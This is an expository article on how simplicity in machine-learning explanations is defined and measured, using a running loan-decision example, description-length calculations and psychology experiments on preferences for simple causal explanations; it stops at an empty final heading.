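# Simplicity in explanations of machine-learning models and how it is measured

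## What simplicity means for a model and its explanation

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to past cases. It takes the facts of a new case, called features, and turns them into an output, such as a price, a diagnosis or a risk of default. Many models combine dozens or hundreds of features through thousands of fitted numbers, so nobody can follow them by reading. Lenders, doctors and regulators still want reasons for the outputs, and the research field that works on supplying them is usually called interpretable machine learning or explainable AI. In this field, an explanation is anything shown to a person to convey how a model reaches its outputs.

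Researchers nearly always want explanations to be simple, but they mean different things by it. Some want an explanation to have few parts. Others want parts that add up without influencing one another, or effects that run in only one direction. A single loan decision can illustrate the differences.

### One loan explained three ways

Suppose a bank turns down an applicant who uses 90 percent of the credit available to her and has been in her job for two years. The bank might have used a formula that multiplies the share of credit used by 60 and subtracts 3 for every year in the job, and declined anyone who scored above 40. She scores 54 minus 6, or 48. The formula is an inherently interpretable model, one designed for people to read directly, so the model is its own explanation. It is sparse, meaning that it uses few features, terms or rules. It is additive, because its output is a sum of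 separate contributions, one for each feature. It is also monotonic, meaning that raising one feature, with the other fixed, never reverses the direction in which the score moves. In this formula, predicted risk always rises with the share of credit used and falls with years in the job.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, fitted a model this short to a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Their points card has five predictors, one of which adds a point if the borrower has eight or more open credit lines and loans.

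An additive model can use curves instead of straight lines. A generalized additive model adds up one curve per feature, and sometimes passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns any number into a probability. Each curve, called a shape function, shows what its feature contributes at each value. In a loan model, the curve for years in the job might fall steeply over the first three years and then flatten out.

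The bank might instead have used a small decision tree. Applicants who use 75 percent of their credit or less get the loan, and those who use more get it only if they have been in the same job for at least five years. The tree is as sparse as the formula and still monotone, but it is not additive, because years in the job matter only for people who use more than 75 percent of their credit. When the effect of one feature depends on the value of another like this, it is called an interaction.

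Suppose a bank uses a model with several hundred trees and forty features, which nobody can read, and sends the applicant a ranked list: credit used, +0.31; a late payment in the spring, +0.12; short time in the job, +0.08. This list is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. It is also a post-hoc explanation, a separate and usually simpler account of a model too complex to read. The fidelity of an explanation is how closely it reproduces the behaviour of the model it explains. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to post-hoc explanations on grounds of fidelity. She argues that they are a second model, often an unreliable one, whereas an inherently interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes.

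The numbers in the ranked list measure differences from a comparison group that somebody has to choose. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) works through a case in which the leading reason changes with that choice. When the comparison narrows to accepted applicants with a more similar history of missed payments, who use 27 percent of their credit on average, revolving credit becomes the largest contribution, even though the applicant's record and the model are the same. The three-line list in the letter also omits this, though the applicant might want to know it.

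### The model, the explanation and the display

Simplicity can describe the model, the explanation, or the way a screen or letter displays the explanation. One can be simple when the others are not. The bank's forty-feature model is complicated, but the list drawn from it is short.

A model can also be of a readable kind and still be far too long. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, trained a classifier to predict default on a public dataset of 395,492 loans. Their equation multiplies 42 features, each raised to its own fitted power. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of 42 terms, and each feature pushes the risk in only one direction. Every part of the equation is visible, but it is too long to read to a customer over the phone. The same researchers then cut it to seven features and restated it as a tally that flags a loan when at least six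 of seven conditions hold, among them high total interest received and a low last payment.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had made the general point a decade earlier. Linear models, which add up weighted features, are reputed to be easier to understand than deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Lipton argues that whether this is true depends on the notion of interpretability. The way a linear model learns is more transparent, but nobody can hold a model with very many features in mind, and when features are heavily engineered, the individual terms no longer make intuitive sense. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, similarly report that a sparse linear model is comprehensible, but one with very many features is not intrinsically more interpretable than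 a compact neural network.

A neural network with three inputs and one middle layer of two units has eleven fitted numbers, while a linear model with one feature for every word in a dictionary has tens of thousands. The network may therefore be easier to grasp as a whole. But someone who only wants to know what one feature does can look up its weight in the linear model, which isn't possible in even a small network.

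The 42 weights can be displayed in a table to six decimals, as bars sorted by length, or behind a button without changing the explanation's content, but deleting 35 of them produces a different explanation. Researchers draw the line between content and presentation in different places. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations by computation. Its criteria include brevity but exclude the explanation's format and the user's control over it, which it treats as matters of presentation. An earlier list by Nauta and colleagues, which the review discusses, classifies brevity as presentation.

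### Fidelity, simulatability and interpretability

A simple explanation can be wrong about the model. In an example from Lumadjeng and colleagues, a formula with three features becomes three warning conditions: high use of credit, short employment and low age. A scorecard gives these 5, 3 and 1 points and flags anyone with 6 or more. A simpler rule, a tally, counts each condition as one and flags anyone with two or more. An applicant with high credit use and short employment gets 8 points and a count of 2, so both rules flag him. A young applicant with short employment and low credit use also has a count of 2 but gets only 4 points, so the tally flags him and the scorecard does not.

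Extreme simplicity is easy to achieve. Dembinsky and colleagues imagine an explanation that names the same concept for every input, which would be as brief and stable as possible but hardly ever correct. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, calls an explanation descriptive if it has the highest fidelity its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some fidelity to suit the user. One of the most common ways to make an explanation persuasive in this sense is to reduce its complexity, for instance by trimming a tree from forty levels to ten. The label is harsh when a bank has merely shortened a list, but it makes clear that some fidelity has been lost.

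A model is usually called simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect the whole model at once and calculate its output (*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, 2026). Researchers measure simulatability by asking people to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, but there is no fixed protocol. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and mentions an earlier study that used the distance between a person's estimate and the true output.

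Having few parts helps with such a task but does not guarantee success. A formula that multiplies credit use to the power 1.4 by months employed to the power −0.9 has only two features, but few people could work it out without a calculator. The tally with seven conditions is longer, but applying it only requires counting to seven. In a large additive model, a reader can study each shape function separately, a property that *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls decomposability, even if she cannot compute the total in her head.

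Interpretability has no agreed definition. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe it as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. This doesn't specify which human or for what purpose. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) show why the purpose matters in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs a reasonably short list with no false entries, since she may act on any of them. A simpler explanation could be worse for a scientist studying a model of protein interactions, who may prefer a long explanation with some false leads she can weed out to a short one that misses a discovery.

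### Simplicity on published lists of criteria

Several groups have listed the properties a good explanation should have, and their lists include simplicity under various names. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) consider only feature attributions. They call an attribution complex when it uses all the features, in which case it may be faithful to the model but too difficult for the user to understand. Subhash and colleagues collected mathematical definitions from the literature and found that almost all fell under four properties. Dembinsky and colleagues arrived at seven criteria.

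| List | Name for simplicity | What it refers to | Other criteria on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | Low complexity | Importance concentrated on few features | Low sensitivity to small input changes; high faithfulness |
| Subhash and colleagues | Complexity or compactness | Cognitive effort needed to understand the explanation | Robustness; faithfulness; homogeneity (equal quality across groups of inputs) |
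| Dembinsky and colleagues | Parsimony | A brief and concise explanation | Plausibility; coverage; fidelity; continuity; consistency; efficiency |

All three lists separate simplicity from fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues also suggest a rough order, in which fidelity comes first and parsimony is worth considering once an explanation is technically sound. They reason that brevity makes an explanation easier to understand but not more reliable.

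These lists of criteria mostly treat simplicity as small size. None of them includes additivity or monotonicity of the model, which belong to the literature on designing models. There, Marcinkevičs and Vogt name both, along with sparsity, among the constraints that interpretable models usually obey. Subhash and colleagues also use the word monotonicity, but for a test of fidelity that checks whether features with larger attributions change the output more.

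Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity by the effort it requires of the user, because that effort affects whether people accept or avoid the explanation. They acknowledge, however, that the computational definitions all measure some form of size. The user's effort is cognitive load, the mental work that a display or task demands, and researchers measure it by ratings, time or errors. Size depends on the explanation alone. One can measure it by counting features or rules, or by description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down in a chosen code.

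However, people don't process what they read in bits. Suppose the bank defines "recent payment trouble" as two missed payments within six months. The definition makes the explanation longer, but a reader who has learned it may handle the phrase as one cognitive chunk, a unit of information that a person treats as a single item. (In some experiments, the term means a newly defined concept like this one.) Counting can't determine whether the new phrase makes the explanation easier or harder to follow.

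### Factors, outcomes and kinds of evidence

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues treat interpretability as a latent property, which nobody can set or measure directly. Designers can set factors that may influence it, such as the number of features, the visibility of the model's workings or the user interface. Researchers can observe outcomes that it may affect, such as how well people simulate, follow or debug a model. On this view, sparsity is a factor and simulatability is an outcome. The claim that simpler models are more interpretable then becomes many claims, one for each pairing of a factor with an outcome, and some can be true while others are false. In their experiments with apartment prices, for instance, a visible two-feature formula was the easiest to simulate, but in several of the experiments visible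 formulas made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes.

A small survey by Lumadjeng and colleagues on loan and fraud models also found that the verdict on simplification depended on which outcome was measured. They showed 36 respondents an equation and three simplified versions of it. Basic comprehension hardly differed between versions, with 92 to 100 percent of answers about the effect of a stated condition correct for each. However, respondents rated the simplified versions as easier. For practical use, people from finance and risk leaned towards an if-then rule, while AI researchers leaned towards points and tallies.

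Methods of testing also differ, and Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation has experts perform the real task, which in the bank's case means loan officers working with actual files. Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as guessing the bank's decision from the letter. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal proxy, such as the number of reasons in the letter. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate after someone has validated them with people. A paper that reports a sparser model as a gain in interpretability assumes that someone has done this for sparsity.

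A computed measure can establish exactly, and with little effort, that one explanation is smaller than another. It can also assess fidelity, which people judge badly by eye. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person who sees an odd explanation cannot tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Tests of how much accuracy or fidelity is lost when someone simplifies a model are also computed measures, but they don't measure whether the simplification helps any reader.

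Finding out how an explanation's simplicity affects readers requires studying people. User studies change a factor and observe an outcome, and their results are most reliable for the task, participants and display that the researchers used. Psychology experiments examine more general habits, such as a preference for explanations with fewer causes. They often involve no machine-learning model, so applying their results to a letter explaining a loan decision takes a further inference. A theoretical argument can show what follows from its premises about minds or models, but whether those premises fit a particular reader is an empirical question.

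Herman's main concern is that researchers who test explanations on people and keep the highest-scoring ones may favour those that match what users already believed, at the expense of fidelity. A short letter that confirmed the applicant's own guess about why the bank refused her could score very well in a satisfaction survey, even if the model had refused her for a different reason.

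## Theoretical arguments for simple explanations

Researchers who want explanations to be simple usually rely on one of three arguments. The first is that people can hold only a few items in mind, so an explanation should have few parts. The second is that an explanation is a hypothesis, and simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The third is that understanding something means having a short description from which one can rebuild the rest. These arguments support different kinds of simplicity, and the second is hard to apply to explanations of models.

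### Limited memory

The memory argument for simple explanations is that people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, and they have to keep an explanation's parts in mind to follow it. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, use the limit on memory to support sparsity, citing the psychologist George Miller for the claim that people can handle only seven plus or minus two cognitive entities at once. They add that very sparse models may oversimplify complicated problems.

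Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, suspected that seven kept turning up in different experiments only by coincidence. He was more cautious about the number than many people who cite him. Psychologists later lowered the estimate for short-term memory to four, plus or minus one, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a study in which people recalled only about three chunks when kept from silently rehearsing.

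The unit used to measure memory capacity matters more than the exact number. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a fixed number of chunks, almost regardless of how much information each chunk contains. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits of information, so someone who can repeat seven digits has retained about 23 bits. If memory held a fixed number of bits, the same person should recall only two or three words drawn at random from a list of a thousand, since each carries about ten bits. In an experiment that Miller reports, people recalled about five such words and about nine binary digits, a far smaller difference than a fixed number of bits would imply.

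One objection is that counting the items on a page doesn't measure how much a reader has to hold in mind, because people can regroup items into larger chunks. Miller describes an experiment by Sidney Smith, who taught people to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0. Smith also drilled himself in the method. He could repeat 12 octal digits (0 to 7), and by packing three binary digits into each, he could repeat 36 binary digits. With larger groups he reached about 40.

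Defenders of short explanations can reply that regrouping takes practice. Smith's other subjects studied a renaming scheme for five or ten minutes, until they said they understood it. Their spans grew, but by less than Smith and Miller had expected. Miller thought the renaming had to be almost automatic, or people would lose part of the next group while renaming the last one. A loan officer who reads files all day may well take in "recent payment trouble" as one item, but an applicant reading her first refusal letter probably can't. The limit applies to the chunks a particular reader forms, and Miller admitted that psychologists were not very definite about what counts as a chunk.

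Limits on how much people can process at once still matter when an explanation is written down. An applicant can reread her letter as often as she likes, but she still has to combine what she reads. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), participants interpreted statistical interactions displayed as graphs. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

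The experimenters chose interactions because people must consider all the variables together and can't easily split the problem into smaller tasks. But readers can split many explanations. Someone adding up 42 weighted features with a pencil needs to keep track of only the current term and the running total, so the length takes time and care but hardly any memory. Limited memory is therefore a good reason to limit how much a reader must consider at once, but a weaker reason to limit total length.

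### Probability and noise

The probability argument starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation E after someone has observed data x. In logarithms,

log P(E | x) = log P(x | E) + log P(E) − log P(x).

The first term on the right measures how well the explanation fits the data. The second is the prior, which is how probable the explanation was before the data were seen, and the third is the same for every explanation. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, point out that adding parameters, exceptions and mechanisms can often improve the fit. A prior that favours simplicity counteracts this. The argument is about how people should weigh simplicity, though psychologists have also tested whether they do weigh it this way.

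The other half of the argument is that a flexible model can match accidents in the data, called noise, which won't recur. Suppose a bank chooses among scorecards with five features and a fixed cut-off, in which each feature is worth a whole number of points from −5 to 5. There are 11⁵, or 161,051, of them. A standard result in learning theory concerns how far a model's true error rate can exceed its error rate on N past cases. With 95 percent probability, the excess is at most

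√[(ln H + ln 20) / 2N],

where H is the number of models the bank could have chosen. For 10,000 independent cases the margin is 2.7 percentage points. With forty features instead of five it grows to 7.0 points, because with so many more scorecards available, one of them is more likely to fit the past cases by luck. Ustun and Rudin give an argument of this general type for small whole-number coefficients.

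But the margin depends only on how many models the bank could have chosen, not on whether anyone can read them. If the bank had listed 161,051 unreadable neural networks before looking at the data, it would have the same guarantee. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) accepts that learning methods need a bias towards simplicity to avoid fitting noise, but denies that simpler rules are necessarily more interpretable.

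The most serious objection is that the argument concerns hypotheses about the world, while an explanation of a fixed model has to be true of that model. Suppose the bank's model learned from a quirk in its training data that applicants with exactly seven credit lines are bad risks. A statistician predicting defaults should ignore the quirk. Someone explaining why the model refused an applicant with seven credit lines has to include it, since it's the reason. There is also no measurement noise to guard against. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers with access to a neural network know all its weights and can compute its output for any input. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain neural networks by their internal computations.)

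A defender of the argument can reply that people who explain models rarely check every input. Forty yes/no features have about 1.1 trillion combinations. An explanation fitted to a few thousand of them is a hypothesis about the rest, and it can overfit just as a model can. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly ask explanations to be fruitful, meaning they should predict observations that were unavailable when the explanations were devised. They also mention a case in which two research groups explained the same model through inconsistent mechanisms, although both explanations appeared valid. A claim about mechanism may remain uncertain even when the outputs are known.

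I think this reply supports only part of the argument. It justifies suspicion of elaborate explanations tested on few inputs, but not the expectation that a model made of several hundred trees has a short, accurate explanation, since its training need not have made it simple. The more inputs people test, the less they need to rely on a prior.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, describes a fellow graduate student who memorized an entire proof in logic for an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician stores much less, mainly the rules of the system and the plan of the proof, and works out the rest. Wilkenfeld argues that understanding is this ability. On his definition, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, if she can generate more useful information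 about it from a shorter accurate description.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that people understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that compresses the observations and lets them reproduce the data or predict new data. They apply this idea to neural networks. If an explanation is supposed to produce understanding, then a good explanation of a model is a short description from which the reader can work out what the model does.

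This argument applies to a fixed model more directly than the argument from probability does. Wilkenfeld considers 22 data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve, and compares that curve with a far more complicated degree-ten polynomial. He accepts, somewhat reluctantly, that the complicated curve gives more understanding to someone who cares only about those 22 points. The quadratic is better for someone who wants to know about future data. A person explaining a fixed model often cares only about that model, including its quirks.

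An obvious objection is that many compressions don't help anyone understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that his account concerns understanding in people, so the relevant compressions are those that a person could use to reconstruct the information. This answers the zip file example, but it means that which explanation gives more understanding depends on what the reader can reconstruct from it as well as on the number of bits.

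Wilkenfeld allows that a scientist who needs a computer to get a precise result may still understand the theory, because she knows what kind of result to expect and how to set up the calculation. Someone who only knows which button starts the program understands little. An applicant who types her details into a bank's online calculator is closer to the second case, even if the instructions are short.

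### Description length in a small model

Wilkenfeld measures compression by minimum description length, a method from statistics that adds two costs:

L(data) = L(rule) + L(data | rule).

Data can be described by a general rule plus whatever else is needed to recover the data from that rule, and each of these two parts has a length. For an explanation of a model, the data are the model's outputs.

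Suppose a bank uses a model with ten yes/no features to decide whether to refuse an applicant. The features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so a table of the model's outputs needs 1,024 bits, one for each combination.

Now suppose the model refuses anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: high credit use, short employment and a recent late payment. Specifying one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. There are 120 ways to choose three features from ten, so specifying the features takes 6.9 bits. The threshold can be at least one, two or three conditions, so specifying it takes another 1.6 bits. The whole rule takes about 8.5 bits.

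If the rule is wrong in some cases, the description can list them as exceptions. Identifying one of 1,024 combinations takes 10 bits, so a rule with 20 exceptions takes about 208.5 bits, plus a few more in a complete code to record the number of exceptions. Without the list, the description takes only 8.5 bits, but the explanation is right about only 98 percent of combinations. With more than 101 exceptions, writing out the table would be shorter.

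Most possible tables of a model's outputs have no short description. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables of 1,024 bits, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so in any one language fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. A short, exact explanation exists only if the model's outputs follow a pattern that the language can express.

### Dependence on the chosen language

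The figure of 8.5 bits assumes a language in which "at least two of these three" is a basic expression. Another language might only allow rules made of clauses joined by "or", where each clause joins two conditions with "and". The bank's rule would then need three clauses: high credit use and short employment, or high credit use and a late payment, or short employment and a late payment. There are 45 possible pairs of features, so each clause takes about 5.5 bits and the whole rule takes about 16.5.

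| Description of the model's outputs | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 2¹⁰ × 1 | 1,024 |
| "At least 2 of these 3 conditions" | log₂ 120 + log₂ 3 | 8.5 |
| The same rule with 20 exceptions | 8.5 + 20 × 10 | 208.5 |
| The same rule as three two-condition clauses | 3 × log₂ 45 | 16.5 |

Changing the language can also reverse which of two rules is simpler. For example, a model might refuse applicants who have either both high credit use and short employment, or both a late payment and low income. In the language of clauses, this rule takes 11 bits, fewer than the rule about two of three conditions. In a language that can only count how many of three conditions hold, the closest rule is wrong for 192 of the 1,024 combinations. Listing those errors at 10 bits each would need more bits than the full table.

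*Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. There are 65,536 ways to sort the combinations of four yes/no features into two groups. A logical language with nine operators can express each way in at most eight symbols. A language whose only operator is "not both" needs up to sixteen, and one with only "or" and "not" needs up to thirty-five.

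Wilkenfeld thinks the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, supports this view. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. A constant of 50 bits would be negligible for a dataset of a million bits. But explanations for people have to be short, and the same constant could easily change which of two explanations is shorter if their lengths are 8.5 and 11 bits.

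Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik add that the theorem doesn't specify how the mind encodes the objects, and that different encodings can change which object is simpler. Researchers also can't easily infer a reader's language from behaviour. In simulations they cite, attempts to recover the correct set of logical operators from data on how learners acquire categories succeeded well under one percent of the time.

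Some researchers prefer a measure that doesn't depend on the reader's knowledge. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) compares interpretability to description length and defines it independently of data and domain knowledge. This definition makes models easier to compare, but it leaves out the learned chunks that Miller's limit is based on.

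### Simplicity in mechanistic interpretability

A neural network's weights and the calculations it performs with them describe it completely and exactly. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't regard the full record of those calculations for a given input as a good explanation, because it compresses nothing. This is despite the fact that the record would be accurate and testable, and would even amount to a formal proof that the input leads to the output.

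The explanatory virtues framework collects properties from the philosophy of science and treats them as signs of a true explanation. It counts simplicity among the three most important and distinguishes three ways to measure it. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation, conciseness is its description length given some background theory, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

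Measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently, as with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a neural network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers have usually measured the simplicity of this description by its sparsity, meaning how few features are active. But naming a feature takes more bits when the dictionary is larger. Ten features from a dictionary of a thousand take about 100 bits to name, while six from a dictionary of a million take about 120, so the sparser description is longer. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, measuring description length instead of sparsity gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, avoided unwanted splitting of features, and made the resulting explanation unique.

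Compact proofs turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about a neural network's accuracy. Under this approach, an explanation is simpler if a computer needs less work to verify the guarantee. Running the network on every input gives a tight guarantee but takes a lot of computation, which a faithful account of the mechanism can reduce. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger networks.

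Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the right measure of simplicity an open question. Their framework doesn't establish that explanations that are simpler by any of the measures are easier to understand. They value simplicity as a sign of truth, so they need some version of the probability argument. In their other paper, they rely on a conjecture that people can understand the general algorithms that neural networks learn, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable if this were false.

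In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) seek to minimize description length. They represent a network as a diagram of connected components and explain each component separately, so that the explanation of the whole follows from the explanations of the parts. Because the network is fully known, they set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it, instead of simply adding the bits needed to describe the errors to the bits needed for the rule. In the bank's case, the shortest explanation would be the 8.5-bit rule if 98 percent faithfulness were required, but it would have to include the list of exceptions again if 100 percent were required.

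The length of an explanation in human terms is hard to measure, so they prove an upper limit for it:

L(explanation) ≤ L(wiring) + L(components) + L(translation).

The last term is the number of bits needed to describe how the components correspond to concepts people use. The proof has two steps. First, describing the whole network takes no more bits than describing its parts and their arrangement. Second, describing the translated version takes no more bits than describing the network and the translation.

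Their example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or wire. As a single block of 256 weights, the classifier comes to 2,096 bits. A version with a shared middle stage comes to 1,824. In that version, the part that identifies the colour also reads the middle stage, which it doesn't need. Removing this connection saves eight weights and one 16-bit element, which reduces the total to 1,744 bits and separates the handling of colours from that of animals.

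Gauderis and colleagues prove that such a change reduces the total if it saves at least as many bits on wiring and components as it adds to the translation. However, the total is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible explanation, so reducing it doesn't prove that this length has fallen. They also don't measure how many bits the translation takes for any actual reader. In the example, they reason that separating colours from animals doesn't increase that number.

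Compression is guaranteed to help if the code assigns shorter descriptions to networks whose components are easier to interpret. But that condition assumes much of what a study of readers would have to find out. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that a concise description isn't necessarily easy for a person to interpret. They also note that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of human readers, and suggest instead a measure designed for observers with limited computing power.

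## Psychology experiments on preferences for simple explanations

Psychologists have measured how strongly people favour simple explanations. In a typical experiment, participants are given a description of an event and two accounts of its causes, then say which is better. The events are often invented illnesses, so that participants can't rely on what they know about real ones.

### The alien-disease task

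Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine being a doctor on the planet Zorg. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Only three diseases cause either symptom. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both, Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels. The students picked the most satisfying explanation from six options, each disease alone and each pair. Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes, so Tritchet's syndrome alone is simpler than Morad's disease plus a Humel infection.

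Experiment 1 had 48 students in two conditions. In the simplicity condition, students did not learn how common the diseases were, and 96 percent explained the symptoms with a single disease. In the probability condition, two diseases could each cause both symptoms. One affected about 50 of the planet's 750 aliens and the other about 73, and 92 percent chose the more common one.

The 96 percent of students who chose the single disease may have done so because it was more probable, rather than because it was simpler. If the diseases are rare and equally common, an alien is more likely to have one than two. Of these students, 39 percent justified their choice by saying it was more likely.

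In Experiment 2, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of 750 aliens had each disease. One group of 18 read that 50 aliens had the disease causing both symptoms, 250 had a second disease and 220 had a third. If the diseases occur independently, about 73 aliens (750 × (250/750) × (220/750)) have both the second and the third, so that pair was about one and a half times as probable as the single disease. Across the eight groups, the odds ranged from 15 to 1 in favour of the single disease to 10 to 1 in favour of the pair.

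Students chose the single disease less often as it became less probable, but 39 percent still chose it when the pair was ten times as probable. Lombrozo summarized the choices with the equation

log(odds of choosing the single disease) = a + b log r,

where r is the probability of the single disease divided by that of the pair. If people chose each explanation as often as it was true, a would be 0 and b would be 1. The estimate of b was 0.80, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. The estimate of a was about 1.3 in favour of the single disease, which corresponds to a factor of nearly 4. As a group, then, the students took the figures into account about as much as they should have, but they started out treating the single disease as about four times as probable. The pair had to be roughly four times as probable before they were equally likely to choose it, or five times if b is kept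 at 0.80.

Each student made only one choice, so the factor of four describes the group. Some students may have ignored the figures while others calculated correctly. Lack of mathematical skill doesn't seem to be the reason, because the 69 percent who solved a separate problem requiring the same kind of multiplication were hardly more likely than the rest to choose the pair.

### Distorted memory and explicit probabilities

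In Experiment 3, 108 students saw the evidence case by case instead of reading totals. For each disease, they saw ten brief screens showing a total of 75 aliens, some of whom tested positive. After choosing an explanation, they estimated how common each disease was. Their choices resembled those in Experiment 2, though the single disease's initial advantage fell to a factor of about two.

| Probability of the single disease relative to the pair | Chose single disease, Experiment 2 | Chose single disease, Experiment 3 |
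|---|---|---|
| 15 times | 94% | 96% |
| 9/10 | 89% | 59% |
| 2/3 | 61% | not tested |
| 1/2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1/10 | 39% | 41% |

The disease that caused both symptoms always affected 5 of the 75 aliens, or about 7 percent. When it was half as probable as the pair, students who had chosen it estimated its frequency at 19 percent on average, and those who had chosen the pair estimated 8 percent. When it was a tenth as probable, the averages were 29 and 10 percent. The second difference was not statistically significant alone, but the two conditions combined showed a clear effect. Students did not overestimate the disease's frequency when it was more probable than the pair or nearly as probable, and they did not misjudge the other two diseases in this way.

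In Experiment 4, Lombrozo removed the preference for the single disease by telling people how many aliens had both diseases. The experiment returned to the case where the pair was one and a half times as probable as the single disease. In the group told that about 73 aliens had both, only 17 percent chose the single disease, compared with 61 percent in Experiment 2. Another group did not get this figure but had to pick the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one. In that group, 46 percent chose the single disease, which was not reliably fewer than in Experiment 2.

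### Counting all causes or only unexplained ones

Lombrozo's task doesn't show which causes people count, because neither disease in the pair has a cause of its own. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) distinguishes two measures: node simplicity, which counts every cause in the explanation, and root simplicity, which counts only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained.

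The measures disagree about a patient called Billy, who is tired and has lost weight. Depression can cause both insomnia and loss of appetite, but each can also arise independently. Two explanations are:

- Depression → insomnia → tiredness, and depression → loss of appetite → weight loss.
- Insomnia → tiredness, and loss of appetite → weight loss, with no depression.

The explanation that includes depression has three causes, but only depression is unexplained. The explanation without it has two causes, both unexplained. Someone who counts all causes should prefer the explanation without depression, while someone who counts only unexplained causes should prefer the one that includes it.

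Pacer and Lombrozo tested a similar arrangement with alien diseases, which they call a diamond. For comparison, they used a chain in which one disease may have caused a second disease, which then causes the symptoms. Adding the earlier disease to a chain increases the number of causes but still leaves only one cause unexplained. After comprehension checks, 36 of 68 online participants remained.

| Structure | Explanation | All causes | Unexplained causes | Chose it |
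|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | With the earlier disease | 3 | 1 | 83% |
| Diamond | Without it | 2 | 2 | 17% |
| Chain | With the earlier disease | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| Chain | Without it | 1 | 1 | 56% |

People preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes. They strongly preferred the longer explanation in the diamond and had no clear preference in the chain. But they might have assumed that two diseases rarely occur together by chance, so in a second experiment 291 participants first saw which diseases each of 120 aliens had. In the chain, their choices then matched the frequencies. In the diamond, they still chose the explanation with one unexplained cause more often than the frequencies warranted, as if they had initially given it a probability of 69 percent.

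A third experiment, with 168 participants, tested whether choosing an explanation distorts memory or faulty memory leads to the choice. Some participants chose an explanation before estimating the frequencies, and others estimated first. When the evidence did not favour the explanation with one unexplained cause, people who chose it overstated its support more if they had chosen first. Choosing an explanation therefore contributed to the distortion.

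Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people value root causes because they compress information that is useful for prediction and intervention. Their fourth experiment, with 117 participants, fits this suggestion, since the preference for the root cause grew as the cause became a more reliable predictor of its effects. However, about half of the people they recruited across the four experiments failed the comprehension checks, so the results apply to readers who followed a fairly intricate text.

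### Satisfaction and absent causes

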